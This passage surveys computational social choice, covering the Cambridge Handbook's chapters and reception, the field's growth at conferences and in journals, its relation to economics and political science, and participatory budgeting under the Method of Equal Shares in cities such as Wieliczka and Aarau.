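The field's history explains how much space the Handbook gives each topic. In *The Future of Computational Social Choice*, a talk for a panel at the Pittsburgh workshop, Endriss (2014) recalled that the subject was at first "almost exclusively about voting". By 2014, he thought, fair division was well established and researchers on matching were moving closer to the field.

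### Fishburn's three classes

Three of the voting chapters divide up the rules that elect a Condorcet winner whenever there is one. The editors took the division from the classical theorist Peter Fishburn, who in 1977 sorted voting rules into three classes, C1, C2 and C3, by how much one needs to know about the ballots to apply them.

A rule in C1 needs only to know who beats whom in one-to-one contests. Copeland's rule, for example, leaves all three candidates tied in the thirteen-voter election where Peter beats Paul, Paul beats James and James beats Peter. A rule in C2 also needs the number of votes in each contest. Kemeny's rule uses these numbers to drop the narrowest majority in the cycle, which puts Peter first. All other rules are in C3 and need more information than the vote counts from these contests.

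Dodgson's rule belongs to C3, as two groups of five voters can show. Each row gives one ballot, from best to worst:

| Voter | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *d*, *b*, *c*, *a* | *d*, *b*, *c*, *a* |
| 2 | *b*, *a*, *c*, *d* | *b*, *c*, *a*, *d* |
| 3 | *b*, *d*, *c*, *a* | *b*, *d*, *a*, *c* |
| 4 and 5 | *a*, *d*, *b*, *c* | *a*, *d*, *b*, *c* |

Every one-to-one contest has the same vote count in both groups. Candidate *a* beats *c* and *d* by 3 to 2 and loses to *b* by 3 to 2, so under Dodgson's rule *a* has to gain one vote against *b*. In the first group, a single swap on the second ballot is enough. In the second group, every voter who prefers *b* to *a* ranks someone between them, so *a* needs two swaps. Candidates *b* and *d* need one swap each in both groups. Candidate *a* therefore ties for first in the first group and loses in the second, which shows that the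 one-to-one vote counts are not enough to determine who wins under Dodgson's rule.

Computing the winner tends to become harder from one class to the next. With ten candidates there are 45 one-to-one contests, however many people vote. Under Copeland's rule, a program only has to add up each candidate's victories. Kemeny's rule needs only the vote counts from those contests, but the program then has to search among 3.6 million rankings. Dodgson's rule requires the ballots themselves, because the program has to calculate which ballots to raise a candidate on and by how many places.

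This is only a tendency, since Fishburn sorted rules by the information they use, not by how hard they are to compute. Slater's rule, which looks for the ranking that reverses the fewest majority results, whatever their margins, is in C1 but is NP-hard. Plurality is in C3, because vote counts in one-to-one contests do not show who came first on each ballot, yet a clerk can apply it in one pass through the ballots. William Zwicker, who explains the classes in the Handbook, warns against concluding that plurality needs more information than Borda's rule. Finding the winner is also exactly as hard under Kemeny's rule as under Dodgson's, since both problems are complete for parallel access to NP. Even so, the classes proved useful for arranging the material. Karl-Dieter Crisman, a mathematician who reviewed the Handbook for the Mathematical Association of America in 2017, liked that the classes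 are more prominent in a computational setting.

### Two introductions from the classical side

Zwicker, a mathematician, wrote the introduction to the voting part, and Thomson, an economist, wrote the one on fair allocation. Both were established scholars of the classical theory. The editors came mainly from computer science and wanted readers from both computer science and economics. Computer scientists could learn from these two chapters what the axioms were for, and economists could start with familiar material before reaching the algorithms. Zwicker also already knew the community, having helped to organise the 2010 Dagstuhl seminar.

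His chapter explains the old quarrel between Borda and Condorcet, drawing on work by Zwicker and the mathematician Donald Saari in the 1990s. Any set of head-to-head results can be split into a circular part and a part that puts the candidates in order. In the thirteen-voter election, Peter beats Paul by 3 votes, Paul beats James by 5 and James beats Peter by 1. The circular part is the average of these margins, 3 votes in each contest. Subtracting it leaves Peter level with Paul, and both of them 2 votes ahead of James. Borda's rule gives the same order, with 14 points each for Peter and Paul and 11 for James. It discards the circular part, while rules that always elect a Condorcet winner use both parts.

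The other five voting chapters are about methods and questions more than particular rules. Conitzer and Toby Walsh cover manipulation, Piotr Faliszewski and Jörg Rothe control and bribery, Lang and Lirong Xia combinations of options, and Craig Boutilier and Jeffrey Rosenschein incomplete ballots. Edith Elkind and Arkadii Slinko ask how to justify a voting rule without axioms. One of their answers is to look for the nearest profile on which everyone would agree who had won. Dodgson's and Kemeny's rules have quite different histories, but both fit this scheme, measure distance in swaps, and differ only in what counts as agreement. Under Dodgson's rule the profile must have a Condorcet winner, while under Kemeny's all the ballots must be identical. Turning the thirteen ballots into copies of Peter, Paul, James takes 16 swaps, which is also that ranking's number of disagreements.

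### Goods, coalitions and judgements

The part on fair allocation combined economists' fairness criteria with the study of algorithms for allocating indivisible goods and dividing cakes. Thomson wrote in his chapter that computer scientists' interest in the subject had been uneven and that they had not yet applied their techniques to parts of it.

In the part on coalition formation, Klaus, David Manlove and Francesca Rossi cover matching, and Haris Aziz and Rahul Savani cover hedonic games, in which people divide into groups and care only about who is in their own group. The three parties in Harrie de Swart's talk at the Amsterdam workshop, each of which always had a better partner available, were in such a game. Georgios Chalkiadakis and Michael Wooldridge write about weighted voting games, in which each member has a number of votes and a proposal needs a fixed total to pass. If three parties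 have 49, 49 and 2 seats in a parliament and a law needs 51 votes, any two parties can pass it and none can alone, so the party with 2 seats has as much power as either of the others. With 27 members there are about 134 million possible coalitions to examine, and the number doubles with each new member, which is why measuring power became a problem for computer scientists.

The last part holds subjects that did not fit elsewhere. In his chapter on judgement aggregation, Endriss deals with groups that vote on connected statements, a problem that legal theorists discovered in courts with several judges. Suppose a firm owes damages only if there was a contract and the firm broke it:

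| | There was a contract | The firm broke it | The firm owes damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The computational side of this problem still seemed neglected in 2007, but by 2016 there was enough work on it for Endriss to include complexity results in a chapter.

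Moshe Tennenholtz and Aviv Zohar apply the classical axiomatic method to the Internet, giving a set of axioms satisfied only by PageRank, the procedure Google used to rank web pages, much as Young and Levenglick had done for Kemeny's rule. Virginia Vassilevska Williams writes about knockout tournaments and whether an organiser can arrange the schedule so that a chosen player wins.

### What the editors left out

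The editors left out mechanism design with money, which is the theory behind auctions and the Clarke tax, because it belonged to a neighbouring field. So did the theory of how coalitions share their gains, which already had its own book, published in 2011. The editors thought other subjects were too immature for a chapter when they planned the book, and gave each of these a few paragraphs in the introduction. Some of them, such as recommending a restaurant to a group of friends or combining the answers of many paid online workers, had more to do with computers than with elections. The rest were closer to the centre of the field.

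Randomised rules were one of these. When two voters want different candidates, any rule that picks a winner without chance is unfair to one of them. In their 2019 survey, Brandt and colleagues describe a rule that extends the idea of a Condorcet winner to lotteries. In the thirteen-voter election, it gives Peter five chances in nine, James three and Paul one. A candidate drawn this way breaks even on average against any of the three. Against Paul, for instance, Peter's 3-vote win in five cases cancels out James's 5-vote loss in three. No other lottery beats this one on average, which makes it a "maximal lottery". One always exists, and a computer can find it in polynomial time, but voters can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences.

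The Handbook also left out iterative voting, in which people see the result and may change their votes. The usual theory of strategic voting looks for situations where nobody can gain by changing only their own vote. These include cases where three or more people all vote for a candidate they all hate, because no single voter can change the result. Reshef Meir and colleagues avoided this problem in 2010 by starting from an actual set of votes. They proved that under plurality, the process always stops if voters change their ballots one at a time and each makes the best available change. In the eleven-voter election from the first section, Paul has 5 votes, Peter 4 and James 2. James's two supporters both prefer Peter to Paul. If ties go to Peter, one of them can make Peter win by switching to him. Nobody can then gain by switching, so the process ends there, and Peter is the Condorcet winner.

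The editors also covered computer-aided proofs only in the introduction. To prove that no voting rule satisfies certain axioms, researchers first show by hand that a rule for a larger election would yield one for a smaller election. They then need to rule out only one small case, which they write as a logical formula and give to a satisfiability solver. Moulin had proved in the 1980s that, with at least four candidates, any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner will sometimes let a voter get a better result by not voting. His proof needed 25 voters. Brandt, Christian Geist and Dominik Peters used a solver to reduce the number to 12 and show that it cannot go lower.

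### The volumes of 2017 and 2019

Endriss (2017), in *Trends in Computational Social Choice*, collected twenty more chapters eighteen months after the Handbook appeared. The book groups the chapters into new situations, new techniques and applications. The first group, listed in COST Action IC1205's *Part I*, opens with randomised rules and committee elections. The 2019 survey then picked six promising areas that, in its authors' view, nobody had yet covered comprehensively. Most of them had been among the Handbook's omissions:

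| Subject | Handbook, 2016 | *Trends*, 2017 | Survey, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electing a committee | part of a chapter | one chapter | one section |
| Randomised rules | a note | one chapter | two sections |
| Iterative voting | a note | one chapter | one section |
| Computer-aided proofs | a note | one chapter | one section |
| Restricted preferences, such as nearly single-peaked ones | a note | one chapter | one section |
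| Sharing out seats and drawing electoral districts | a note | two chapters | none |
| Mechanism design with money | a note | none | none |

Committee elections, the subject that has grown most since the Handbook, were not on the editors' list of omissions. Lang and Xia treated electing a committee as one case of choosing a combination of options, which understates how many different things people may want from a committee. Suppose a hundred voters fill two seats. Eighty rank the candidates *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, and twenty rank them *c*, *d*, *a*, *b*. One method elects the two candidates with the most Borda points, *a* with 260 and *b* with 160. The political scientist John Chamberlin and the economist Paul Courant proposed another in 1983, which counts only the points that each voter gives to their favourite member of the committee. Under this method *a* and *b* together earn 260, while *a*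 and *c* earn 300, because every voter then has their first choice on the committee. The first method suits a jury drawing up a shortlist, while the second suits a parliament. For many committee rules, including Chamberlin and Courant's, finding the winning committee is NP-hard.

Teaching took longer to catch up. Aziz (2016) listed deterministic single-winner rules among the field's best-studied settings. In *Future Directions*, slides for his Amsterdam course, Endriss (2019) still listed randomised and committee rules as future topics. At the 2025 Vienna workshop, decisions with several winners filled a whole afternoon. Computer-aided proofs have also spread well beyond voting, since researchers used a satisfiability solver to find the first counterexample to envy-freeness up to any good. Specialists were studying how to share out seats long before computer scientists arrived, and mechanism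 design with money has remained with auction researchers.

### How readers received it

The fullest assessment from the classical side came from Maurice Salles of the University of Caen, who reviewed the Handbook by Brandt and colleagues in the journal *Œconomia* in 2017. He said he could find no defects or weaknesses, and called Zwicker's chapter a gem and Thomson's a masterpiece of exposition. He questioned the section title "Coalition Formation" because one would expect time to matter when coalitions form, and it plays almost no role in those chapters. He was also unconvinced by one of the field's founding ideas, since in his view computational difficulty has not been a major obstacle to voters trying to manipulate elections.

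Salles also compared the book with the two-volume *Handbook of Social Choice and Welfare*, which Arrow, Amartya Sen and Kotaro Suzumura edited in 2002 and 2010. The older volumes deal at length with welfare, rights, justice, poverty and freedom, which were much of what Sen and his colleagues thought the subject was about. Salles found that the two works hardly overlap on these topics, and that the computational book had much more in common with a 2015 handbook on voting that leaned towards political science. He thought this was because many theoretical questions do not require computation. One can discuss what makes a society just without running a procedure, but an election has to produce a winner. Brandt and his co-editors refer readers to the older handbook as the authority on the classical theory.

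Other reviewers recommended the book but warned that it was difficult. Crisman judged that the editors had achieved their aim of an authoritative overview, but found the writing often too terse and advised teachers to look elsewhere for a textbook. Roman Seidl, who reviewed it for a journal on social simulation, thought most chapters would be hard for beginners. This difficulty matters because the book is meant for economists as well as computer scientists, and its introduction has only a few pages on complexity theory.

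The editors did more to make the Handbook affordable than to make it easy to read. The hardback sells for 78 dollars, but the digital edition was free from the start. At first readers needed a password to open it. They could legally share the password with anyone, according to ILLC's *New Book*, an announcement by Endriss's institute in Amsterdam. Cambridge University Press dropped the password in May 2017. Seidl counted 131 citations of the Handbook on Google Scholar on 16 March 2018, 83 of them since the start of 2017. The publisher has not announced a second edition, so the chapters still describe the field as it stood around the end of 2014.

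## How the field grew, and how far it joined economics and political science

The field's growth is easiest to follow at AAMAS, the annual conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems. Hemaspaandra found nothing on computational social choice in the table of contents for 2003, but counted four sessions on it in 2017, with 21 papers. That was more sessions than any other topic had that year.

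For later years, counts can be made from conference programmes. AAMAS 2024 and Cyprus Conferences' *Overview Program* list the sessions of the 2024 and 2026 AAMAS conferences. AAAI (2026), which runs one of the largest general conferences on artificial intelligence, published the contents of its game theory track. EC 2026's *Main Technical Program* (2026) covers the conference on economics and computation, where computer scientists and economists meet most often.

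| Meeting | What counts as the field | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AAMAS 2003 | "Social choice", "election" or "vote" in the contents list | none |
| AAMAS 2017 | Sessions on computational social choice | 4 sessions, the most of any topic |
| AAMAS 2024 | Sessions on social choice, including coalitions | 6 of 35 sessions |
| AAMAS 2026 | Sessions on social choice, voting, participatory budgeting, fairness, coalitions and matching | at least 6 of 50 sessions |
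| AAAI 2026 | Papers on voting or fair division, judging by title | about 40 of the 85 papers on game theory |
| EC 2026 | Sessions on social choice or fair division | 8 of 72 sessions |

These rows are not one continuous series, because organisers redraw their categories every few years, but they show that the field grew quickly up to about 2017 and then kept its place at conferences that were also growing fast. It no longer leads at AAMAS, where reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, had ten sessions in 2024. IFAAMAS's *Proceedings of the 23rd International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems* (2024) record 110 submissions in social choice and cooperative games out of about 850, second to reinforcement learning with 242. Reviewers accepted 39 per cent of the 110 as full papers, the highest rate of the eleven areas, compared with 28 per cent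 for the next highest. The papers may have been better, but a small community whose members review one another's work may also be more lenient.

By 2026 social choice no longer had its own area at AAMAS. IFAAMAS's *Welcome Message from the Chairs* (2026) reports 285 submissions to the area "Game Theory and Economic Paradigms", 45 per cent more than the 197 submitted two years earlier to the two areas that covered roughly the same ground. Over the same period, the number of papers under review at the whole conference rose by 60 per cent.

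The kind of work changed too. Of the 21 papers Hemaspaandra counted in 2017, seven had "complexity" in their titles, as did only two other papers in the entire conference. Of the 21 papers in the first three social choice sessions of 2024, one did. In *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice*, Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2024) write that researchers now pursue non-computational approaches, such as the study of axioms, as vigorously as the algorithms the field first focused on. They found 163 papers with experiments on elections at the AAAI, IJCAI and AAMAS conferences from 2010 to 2023. Most years after 2016 had more of these papers than the years before, though the number fell sharply in 2021 and jumped in 2023.

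### The view from the journals

Anyone who looked for the field in journals would think it much smaller. KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, sorts the papers in Web of Science, a database made up largely of journal articles, into clusters according to how they cite one another. One cluster of 1,435 papers deals with voting. Web of Science assigns each journal to one or more subjects, so some papers count twice:

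| Subject of the journal | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 815 | 57% |
| Mathematical methods in the social sciences | 504 | 35% |
| Political science | 342 | 24% |
| Artificial intelligence | 79 | 6% |
| Theory and methods of computer science | 57 | 4% |

Judging by the table alone, economists dominate the study of voting and computer scientists are outsiders. *Social Choice and Welfare* alone published 273 of the papers, while the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published 21, the same number that the AAMAS conference presented in four sessions in 2017.

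The count for computer science is low mostly because its researchers publish their main results in conference proceedings, which a database of journals largely misses. For example, the keyword "computational social choice" appears on 38 papers in the cluster. These are 76 per cent of the papers in the database that carry it, so the whole database has about 50. Boehmer and colleagues found three times as many papers at three conferences, although they counted only those with experiments on elections. Some relevant papers also lack the keyword, because authors need not use it, and Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick could not have used it in 1989.

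References have the same gap. KTH reports that papers in an earlier version of the cluster had about 25 references on average, of which 32 per cent led to other papers in the database. The clusters are therefore based on about eight references per paper. The rest presumably lead to books, working papers, proceedings and older articles.

The political science figure needs correcting in the other direction, because *Public Choice*, a journal on the border between economics and political science, published 148 of the papers. The *American Political Science Review*, the leading general journal in political science, published 29.

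Two findings in these data are harder to dismiss. Between the earlier and the later version, the number of papers with the keyword rose from 25 to 38 while the cluster itself shrank slightly, so computational work made up a growing share even in journals. The computational papers are also in the same cluster as the classical work on Condorcet and Borda, so citations link the two. The clusters do not show the direction of these citations, but most probably run from the newer work to the older, since almost any paper on the complexity of Kemeny's rule has to mention Kemeny.

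### Two publishing calendars

A computer scientist can submit a proof to a conference with a fixed deadline, answer the reviewers once and have a decision within a few months. A rejected paper usually goes to the next conference. An economist sends the same proof to a journal, where referees may ask for one or more rounds of revision, and the paper may circulate as a working paper for years in the meantime. Economists' careers depend on a few articles in leading journals, while computer scientists' careers depend on a longer list of conference papers.

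These habits put co-authors from the two disciplines at odds. The economist wants to save a joint theorem for a journal, but waiting for one may delay the computer scientist by a year or more in a fast-moving, competitive field. EC therefore lets authors publish a one-page abstract in its proceedings and keep the full paper for a journal. Its 2026 programme also had two sessions called "Highlights Beyond EC", where economists could present work without submitting it to the conference. COMSOC has no formal proceedings.

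Submissions to the COMSOC workshop in Vienna show how authors use that freedom. The workshop received 102, a record and more than twice the 48 of 2006. The chairs rejected four without review. Of the other 98, 31 had already appeared in a peer-reviewed conference or journal, 28 were under review at one, and 39 were neither. Three in five of these papers had therefore been published or submitted elsewhere, and their authors came for the discussion. Attendance has hardly changed since 2006, so the growth in submissions has mostly meant more competition for a place on the programme.

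### Economists

Brandt and colleagues claimed in the Handbook's introduction that computer scientists had arguably contributed to "a revival of social choice theory as a whole". If that is true, economists should have noticed the computer scientists' work.

Some economists clearly read the field's work. In 2020 the Society for Social Choice and Welfare gave its prize to Ariel Procaccia, a computer scientist whose doctoral thesis was on computational voting theory. In 2015 he had won the Computers and Thought Award, which artificial intelligence researchers give to someone under 35, partly for his work on computational social choice. The Game Theory Society's Kalai Prize for 2024 (the University of Illinois dates it to 2023) went to the paper on the product rule that he wrote with the economist Hervé Moulin and four others. This recognition from both sides shows that the best work in the field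 can satisfy economists, but prize committees read only a few people's papers, so their awards don't show how many economists read the rest.

Economists also help run the field's meetings. Moulin and Clemens Puppe sat on the programme committee for Vienna, and the economist Jean-François Laslier co-authored a talk there on the votes that parties lose when they fall below the threshold for entering parliament. In the other direction, Peters (2025), in *Call for Papers*, invited members of the Online Social Choice and Welfare Forum to a half-day workshop on new directions in social choice at that year's EC. The message went out nine days before the deadline, and the organisers asked for short versions of papers. That was enough time for someone with a finished conference paper, but it left little time to start a new one.

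Economists attend EC in large numbers, and the 2026 programme had whole sessions on econometrics, contract theory and how to design the information that people receive. But computer scientists wrote most of the sixteen papers in the four sessions on social choice. The disciplines mix more on matching, which had five sessions. The economists Ran Shorrer and Assaf Romm, for example, presented a paper there with the computer scientist Avinatan Hassidim.

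The claim about a revival is weakest where it says "as a whole". Maurice Salles, reviewing the Handbook from the classical side, found that it hardly overlapped with the older theory of welfare, rights and justice. KTH's limited data are consistent with his view. Three-quarters of the papers with the keyword "computational social choice" are in the voting cluster, which is only one part of a family of nearly 10,000 papers. Other parts deal with Arrow's theorem and social welfare, strategyproof rules, or judgement aggregation. Fair division would have done better in a count of conference papers, and computer scientists did revive the problem of cutting a cake without envy by settling questions that had been open for decades. But counts of conference papers show only that computer scientists took up the subject, not that economists came back to it.

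Computer scientists were not the only people to bring computers to social choice. Diss and Kamwa (2020), in *Simulations in Models of Preference Aggregation*, describe social choice theory as one of the areas of economics where simulation has boomed. Simulation is a different use of computers, but some political scientists call it computational social choice.

### The other computational social choice

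In 2015, a year before the Cambridge Handbook appeared, Edward Elgar published the *Handbook of Social Choice and Voting*, edited by the economist Jac Heckelman and the political scientist Nicholas Miller. Its fifth chapter, Robi Ragan's fourteen-page *Computational Social Choice* (2015), has the same title as an earlier survey by Brandt, Conitzer and Endriss but, judging by the works it cites, covers a different subject.

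The economics index IDEAS lists about twenty of the works that Ragan cites. They include Gibbard and Satterthwaite, whose theorem started the argument over manipulation, but none of the papers on how hard manipulation is. IDEAS covers only one economics database, so conference papers would not appear. But that database includes *Social Choice and Welfare*, where Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick published in 1989, so their papers would probably be listed if Ragan had cited them. The list does include many computer simulations and a handbook on agent-based economics, in which programs act as buyers, sellers or firms.

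David Klahr's *A Computer Simulation of the Paradox of Voting* appeared in the *American Political Science Review* in 1966, 23 years before the first hardness proofs. The paradox is Condorcet's, in which majorities prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*. With three voters and three candidates, its frequency can be worked out by hand. Each voter has six possible rankings, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. A cycle arises only when the three voters hold the rankings *a*, *b*, *c*; *b*, *c*, *a*; and *c*, *a*, *b*, in any order, or the three reversed rankings. That makes 12 profiles, or one in eighteen. With 25 voters and eight candidates there are too many profiles to check, so a program draws 10,000 at random and counts those with cycles. Its estimate will usually be within a percentage point of the true figure.

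In this sense of the term, the computer replaces an experiment or algebra that is too difficult. Bartholdi and his colleagues did not need to run a program, because they were studying the difficulty of the calculation itself. Michael Laver's *Policy and the Dynamics of Political Competition* (2005), also on Ragan's list, shows how similar work in the two senses can be while remaining distinct. Laver's parties are small programs that follow simple rules, such as continuing in the same direction if the last policy change won votes. Ephrati and Rosenschein also wrote about programs that pursue their own goals, but theirs were meant to be real programs that had to reach a decision, whereas Laver's represented human politicians whose behaviour he wanted to understand.

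Craig Tovey, who co-wrote the 1989 papers, is the one name that connects the lists. Ragan cites his 2010 article on an algorithm for a problem in the geometry of voting. Tovey also kept working on computational social choice, and in 2024 he had a paper at AAMAS on how tie-breaking affects the chance of manipulation. There is little other contact in the index. It lists the twenty works closest to Ragan's chapter, based on whether they cite the same literature or are cited by the same later authors. Only one of them is about the complexity of voting, a 2015 article on how a chair can control an election.

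The descriptions of the two handbooks also name different disciplines. Edward Elgar recommends its book to people in economics, political science, mathematics, philosophy, law "and other fields", but does not name computer science. The abstract of the Handbook by Brandt and colleagues places the field between computer science and economics. Lang and colleagues count political science among the disciplines that social choice theorists come from, but their list of the newcomers they hope to reach includes political scientists only under "related fields". Hannu Nurmi, the Finnish political scientist whom Bartholdi's group credited with the idea of ranking rules by how hard they are to exploit, wrote a recommendation for the Elgar volume.

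### What each discipline wants to know

The lack of contact is partly a matter of journals and partly one of questions. Much of what Ragan cites deals with spatial voting, a model in which policies are points on a map and each voter prefers whatever is nearest to their own ideal. Suppose three legislators are deciding how much extra to spend on schools and on roads, in billions. Ann wants nothing for either, Ben wants 4 for schools and nothing for roads, and Carl wants nothing for schools and 4 for roads. The table gives each legislator's distance from four possible budgets:

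| Schools, roads | Ann | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 2, 2 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2, 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Each budget beats the one above it by two votes to one, and the first beats the last because Ben and Carl both prefer 1, 1 to 0, 0. The legislature could therefore keep replacing one budget with another forever.

Researchers in Arrow's tradition ask which rules for choosing among four options have good properties whatever the voters' preferences. Their results are theorems about every possible set of preferences, so a single counterexample, however strange, is enough to refute one. Computer scientists ask how long it takes to apply such a rule when there are forty budget lines and thousands of combinations, and they are satisfied with an algorithm or a proof that a fast one is unlikely to exist. Both groups can do this work without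 studying a real legislature.

A political scientist is more likely to start from the observation that real legislatures do not cycle forever. Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle in *Why So Much Stability* (1981), and in the same year Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast answered that legislatures have rules about who may propose what. Suppose legislators must vote on schools and roads separately, starting with spending of 1 on each. Ann and Carl cut schools to 0, and Ann and Ben then cut roads to 0. The process stops there because only Ben wants more for schools and only Carl wants more for roads. Both would still prefer the starting point, but they could return to it only by changing the two amounts at once, which the procedure forbids. A result of this kind is an explanation, so its success depends on whether actual committees behave that way.

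The field's experiments have also done little to attract political scientists, because most of them use no real ballots. Boehmer and colleagues found 130 papers with experiments on ranked ballots. In 81 of them, all the ballots came from a random model. In 21 the only model was impartial culture, under which every ranking is equally likely, and which Boehmer and colleagues call "highly unrealistic". Only 18 papers relied entirely on real ballots, and the most popular real data set was a survey of sushi preferences. Papers on approval voting used real data more often (20 of 35), mostly from cities that let residents vote on part of the budget.

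Researchers have reasons to use random models besides indifference to real data. Testing an algorithm takes thousands of elections of every size, and few governments publish complete ballots. Random models also let researchers change a single feature, such as the number of candidates, and keep the rest fixed. They may be all that is needed to answer a question about running time, but they are a poor guide to how often a voting rule goes wrong in practice.

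The borrowing has gone both ways. John Chamberlin and Paul Courant published their rule for electing committees in the *American Political Science Review* in 1983, and computer scientists have since built a large literature on it. In her talk *Beyond Sushi* at the Vienna workshop, the mathematician Moon Duchin proposed that researchers take guidance from law and policy on what words such as "proportionality" should mean. She also offered statistics from political elections to help them build more realistic models of voters.

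## From theorems to use in cities and software

In 2013 Nicholas Mattei and Toby Walsh announced PrefLib, an online library of rankings from elections, competitions and surveys that researchers can use to test voting rules on real ballots. The rankings are stored in common formats so that one program can read them all, and they include a survey in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. PrefLib made real ballots easy to get, but Boehmer and colleagues found that most researchers kept using randomly generated ones. Baumeister and colleagues point to research by Stanisław Szufa and others showing that preferences differ substantially from one domain to another, so a rule that works well for sushi rankings may work badly for rankings of political parties.

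Pabulib covers only participatory budgeting. *Participatory Budgeting* (2023) introduced the library together with free tools for analysing it. In 2026 Pabulib contained 1,987 files from 30 cities, with 37,522 projects and about 8.5 million vote records. A city that votes by district can supply dozens of files for one year, as Bydgoszcz did with 59. In 35 of the 201 files in the latest large update, the budget covered every project on the ballot, so those files don't help in comparing rules for choosing projects.

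Researchers can recount the ballots from a real vote under a different rule. *Participatory Budgeting* used such recounts to compare the usual method, which funds the projects with the most votes, with a newer one called the Method of Equal Shares, and found the newer method considerably fairer. Many cities divide their budgets among districts beforehand so that the largest districts can't take everything. The recounts suggested that this is often unnecessary under a proportional rule, and that residents would be better off voting on all the city's projects together. Pabulib now has a tab that compares the two methods. However, a recount assumes that people would have cast the same ballots and proposed the same projects under the other rule.

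### How the Method of Equal Shares works

Counting votes project by project can leave out large groups. In an example the University of Warsaw gives from the city's 2021 vote, 39 per cent of voters directed 46 per cent of the money to cycling projects. Renovating a school running track would have cost 3.2 per cent of the money and had the votes of another 4.5 per cent, but it got nothing.

Dominik Peters and Piotr Skowron published the idea behind Equal Shares in 2020 and, with Grzegorz Pierczyński, a version for budgets in 2021. They wanted to prove that a rule could represent groups of voters in proportion to their size. The method gives each voter an equal share of the budget in virtual money, which can pay only for projects that the voter supports. As its designers' website sets out in *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares*, it then repeats the same few steps:

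1. Drop every project whose supporters cannot cover its cost with the money they have left.
2. Count the remaining projects' votes, leaving out supporters who have run out of money.
3. Fund the project with the most votes and divide its cost as equally as possible among its supporters.
4. Go back to the first step, and stop when no projects remain.

Suppose the budget is 100 and there are ten voters, so each controls 10. Projects A and B cost 50 each, and the same six voters support both. Project C costs 40 and has the support of the other four. Choosing by vote count funds A and B, with six votes each, and four voters get nothing although they are two-fifths of the electorate. Equal Shares proceeds differently (A and B tie, and a tie-break favours A):

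| Stage | Each of the six has | Each of the four has | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | A and B have six votes each, C has four |
| Round 1 | 1.67 | 10 | A wins, and its supporters pay 8.33 each |
| Round 2 | 1.67 | 0 | B drops out, because its supporters have only 10 left between them; C wins |

Everyone now gets one project they voted for. In larger elections, some supporters of a project have money left but not enough for an equal share of its cost. They pay what they have and count as a fraction of a vote. If most supporters pay 10 and one has only 5, that person counts as half a vote.

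The two projects in the example cost 90, so 10 remains. That isn't enough for B, but a real election would usually include cheaper projects. Suppose project D costs 10 and three of the six support it. Those three have 5 left between them after paying for A, so D fails and the 10 stays unspent. Cities therefore add a completion step, which raises the voters' shares a little at a time and reruns the whole method. Shares of 11 change nothing. With shares of 12, the three have 3.67 each after paying for A, which is enough for D, and the budget is used up. The procedure stops when no other project would fit into the real budget, or when the next increase would overspend it.

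Without this completion step, the method spends only about 60 to 70 per cent of the budget in simulations with Warsaw's ballots, according to *Completion of the Method of Equal Shares*. The main reason is that many people vote for only one or two projects, and if those lose, their share of the money cannot go to anything else. When everyone votes for at least eight projects, the method spends more than 90 per cent in the simulations. But the more the completion step has to raise the shares, the more virtual money stays with voters who cannot use it, and the less equal the voters' influence becomes. A city could instead save the leftover money for the following year, or spend it on something flexible, as Chicago did when it repaired potholes.

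The University of Warsaw writes that there are virtually no arguments against the method and that it resists manipulation, but the second claim is too strong. Without the completion step, one of D's supporters can gain by leaving A and B off the ballot. The other five still pay for A, at 10 each, and the manipulator keeps 10, which is exactly enough to buy D. Economists call this free-riding. It works only for someone who can predict that A will win anyway, which is harder in a town with several thousand voters.

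### The first cities

Wieliczka, a small Polish city on the outskirts of Kraków, was the first to use the method, in April 2023. It had a tie to the researchers through earlier personal contacts, and it limited the trial to a separate budget for environmental projects. Other places followed:

| Place | Vote | Money | Voters | Projects funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wieliczka, Poland | April 2023 | 1,000,000 złoty | 6,586 | 30 of 64 |
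| Aarau, Switzerland | June 2023 | 50,000 francs | about 1,700 | 17 of 33 |
| Świecie, Poland | September 2023 | 1,070,000 złoty | 2,553 | 17 of 22 |
| Winterthur, Switzerland (culture committee) | 2025 | 378,901 francs | 38 | 43 of 121 |

The team that introduced the method in Wieliczka published its analysis on the day of the vote, in *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (2023). Eighteen per cent of voters got none of the projects they had voted for. Choosing projects by vote totals, with the same ballots, would have raised this to 28 per cent and left the southern part of the municipality without a project. Equal Shares left out four expensive projects with 1,453 votes in total, and the savings paid for eleven others with 2,414. These are good results, but the rule's designers calculated them, using measures on which a proportional rule should do well.

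The budget came to about 151 złoty per voter, but the completion step more than doubled each voter's share to 313 złoty. Together, voters therefore had more than 2 million złoty of virtual money and spent less than half of it. Half of them had voted for just one project.

The method also lets a city explain in terms of money why each losing project failed. In Wieliczka, 292 people voted for a playground that cost 74,000 złoty. They started with about 92,000 and spent 18,700 on more popular projects, which left them 700 short. Another project, which cost 50,000 złoty, failed because its supporters had 49,998.

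Świecie learned from Wieliczka's ballots. According to *Świecie 2023*, the town required residents to vote for at least three projects and barred any project whose share of the voters was less than a third of its share of the budget. One project that would have taken 48.2 per cent of the money was barred because 14.7 per cent of voters supported it, short of the 16.1 per cent it needed.

Aarau ran its vote as a joint experiment with three universities and published a frank account of it. Odermatt, Good and Najdl (2025), in *Stadtidee*, report that residents submitted 161 ideas, exceeding the target of 100, but that only about 1,700 people voted, against a target of 5,000. By December 2024 nine of the seventeen winning projects were finished, five had extensions and three had failed, one of them for lack of a suitable plot of land. The city had spent about 29,000 francs on the projects and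 59,000 on outside help, publicity and events, not counting staff time. Most of that was the cost of running a participatory budget for the first time, and the research added to the work. Little of this can be blamed on the voting rule, but a better rule does not bring in voters or make an idea feasible.

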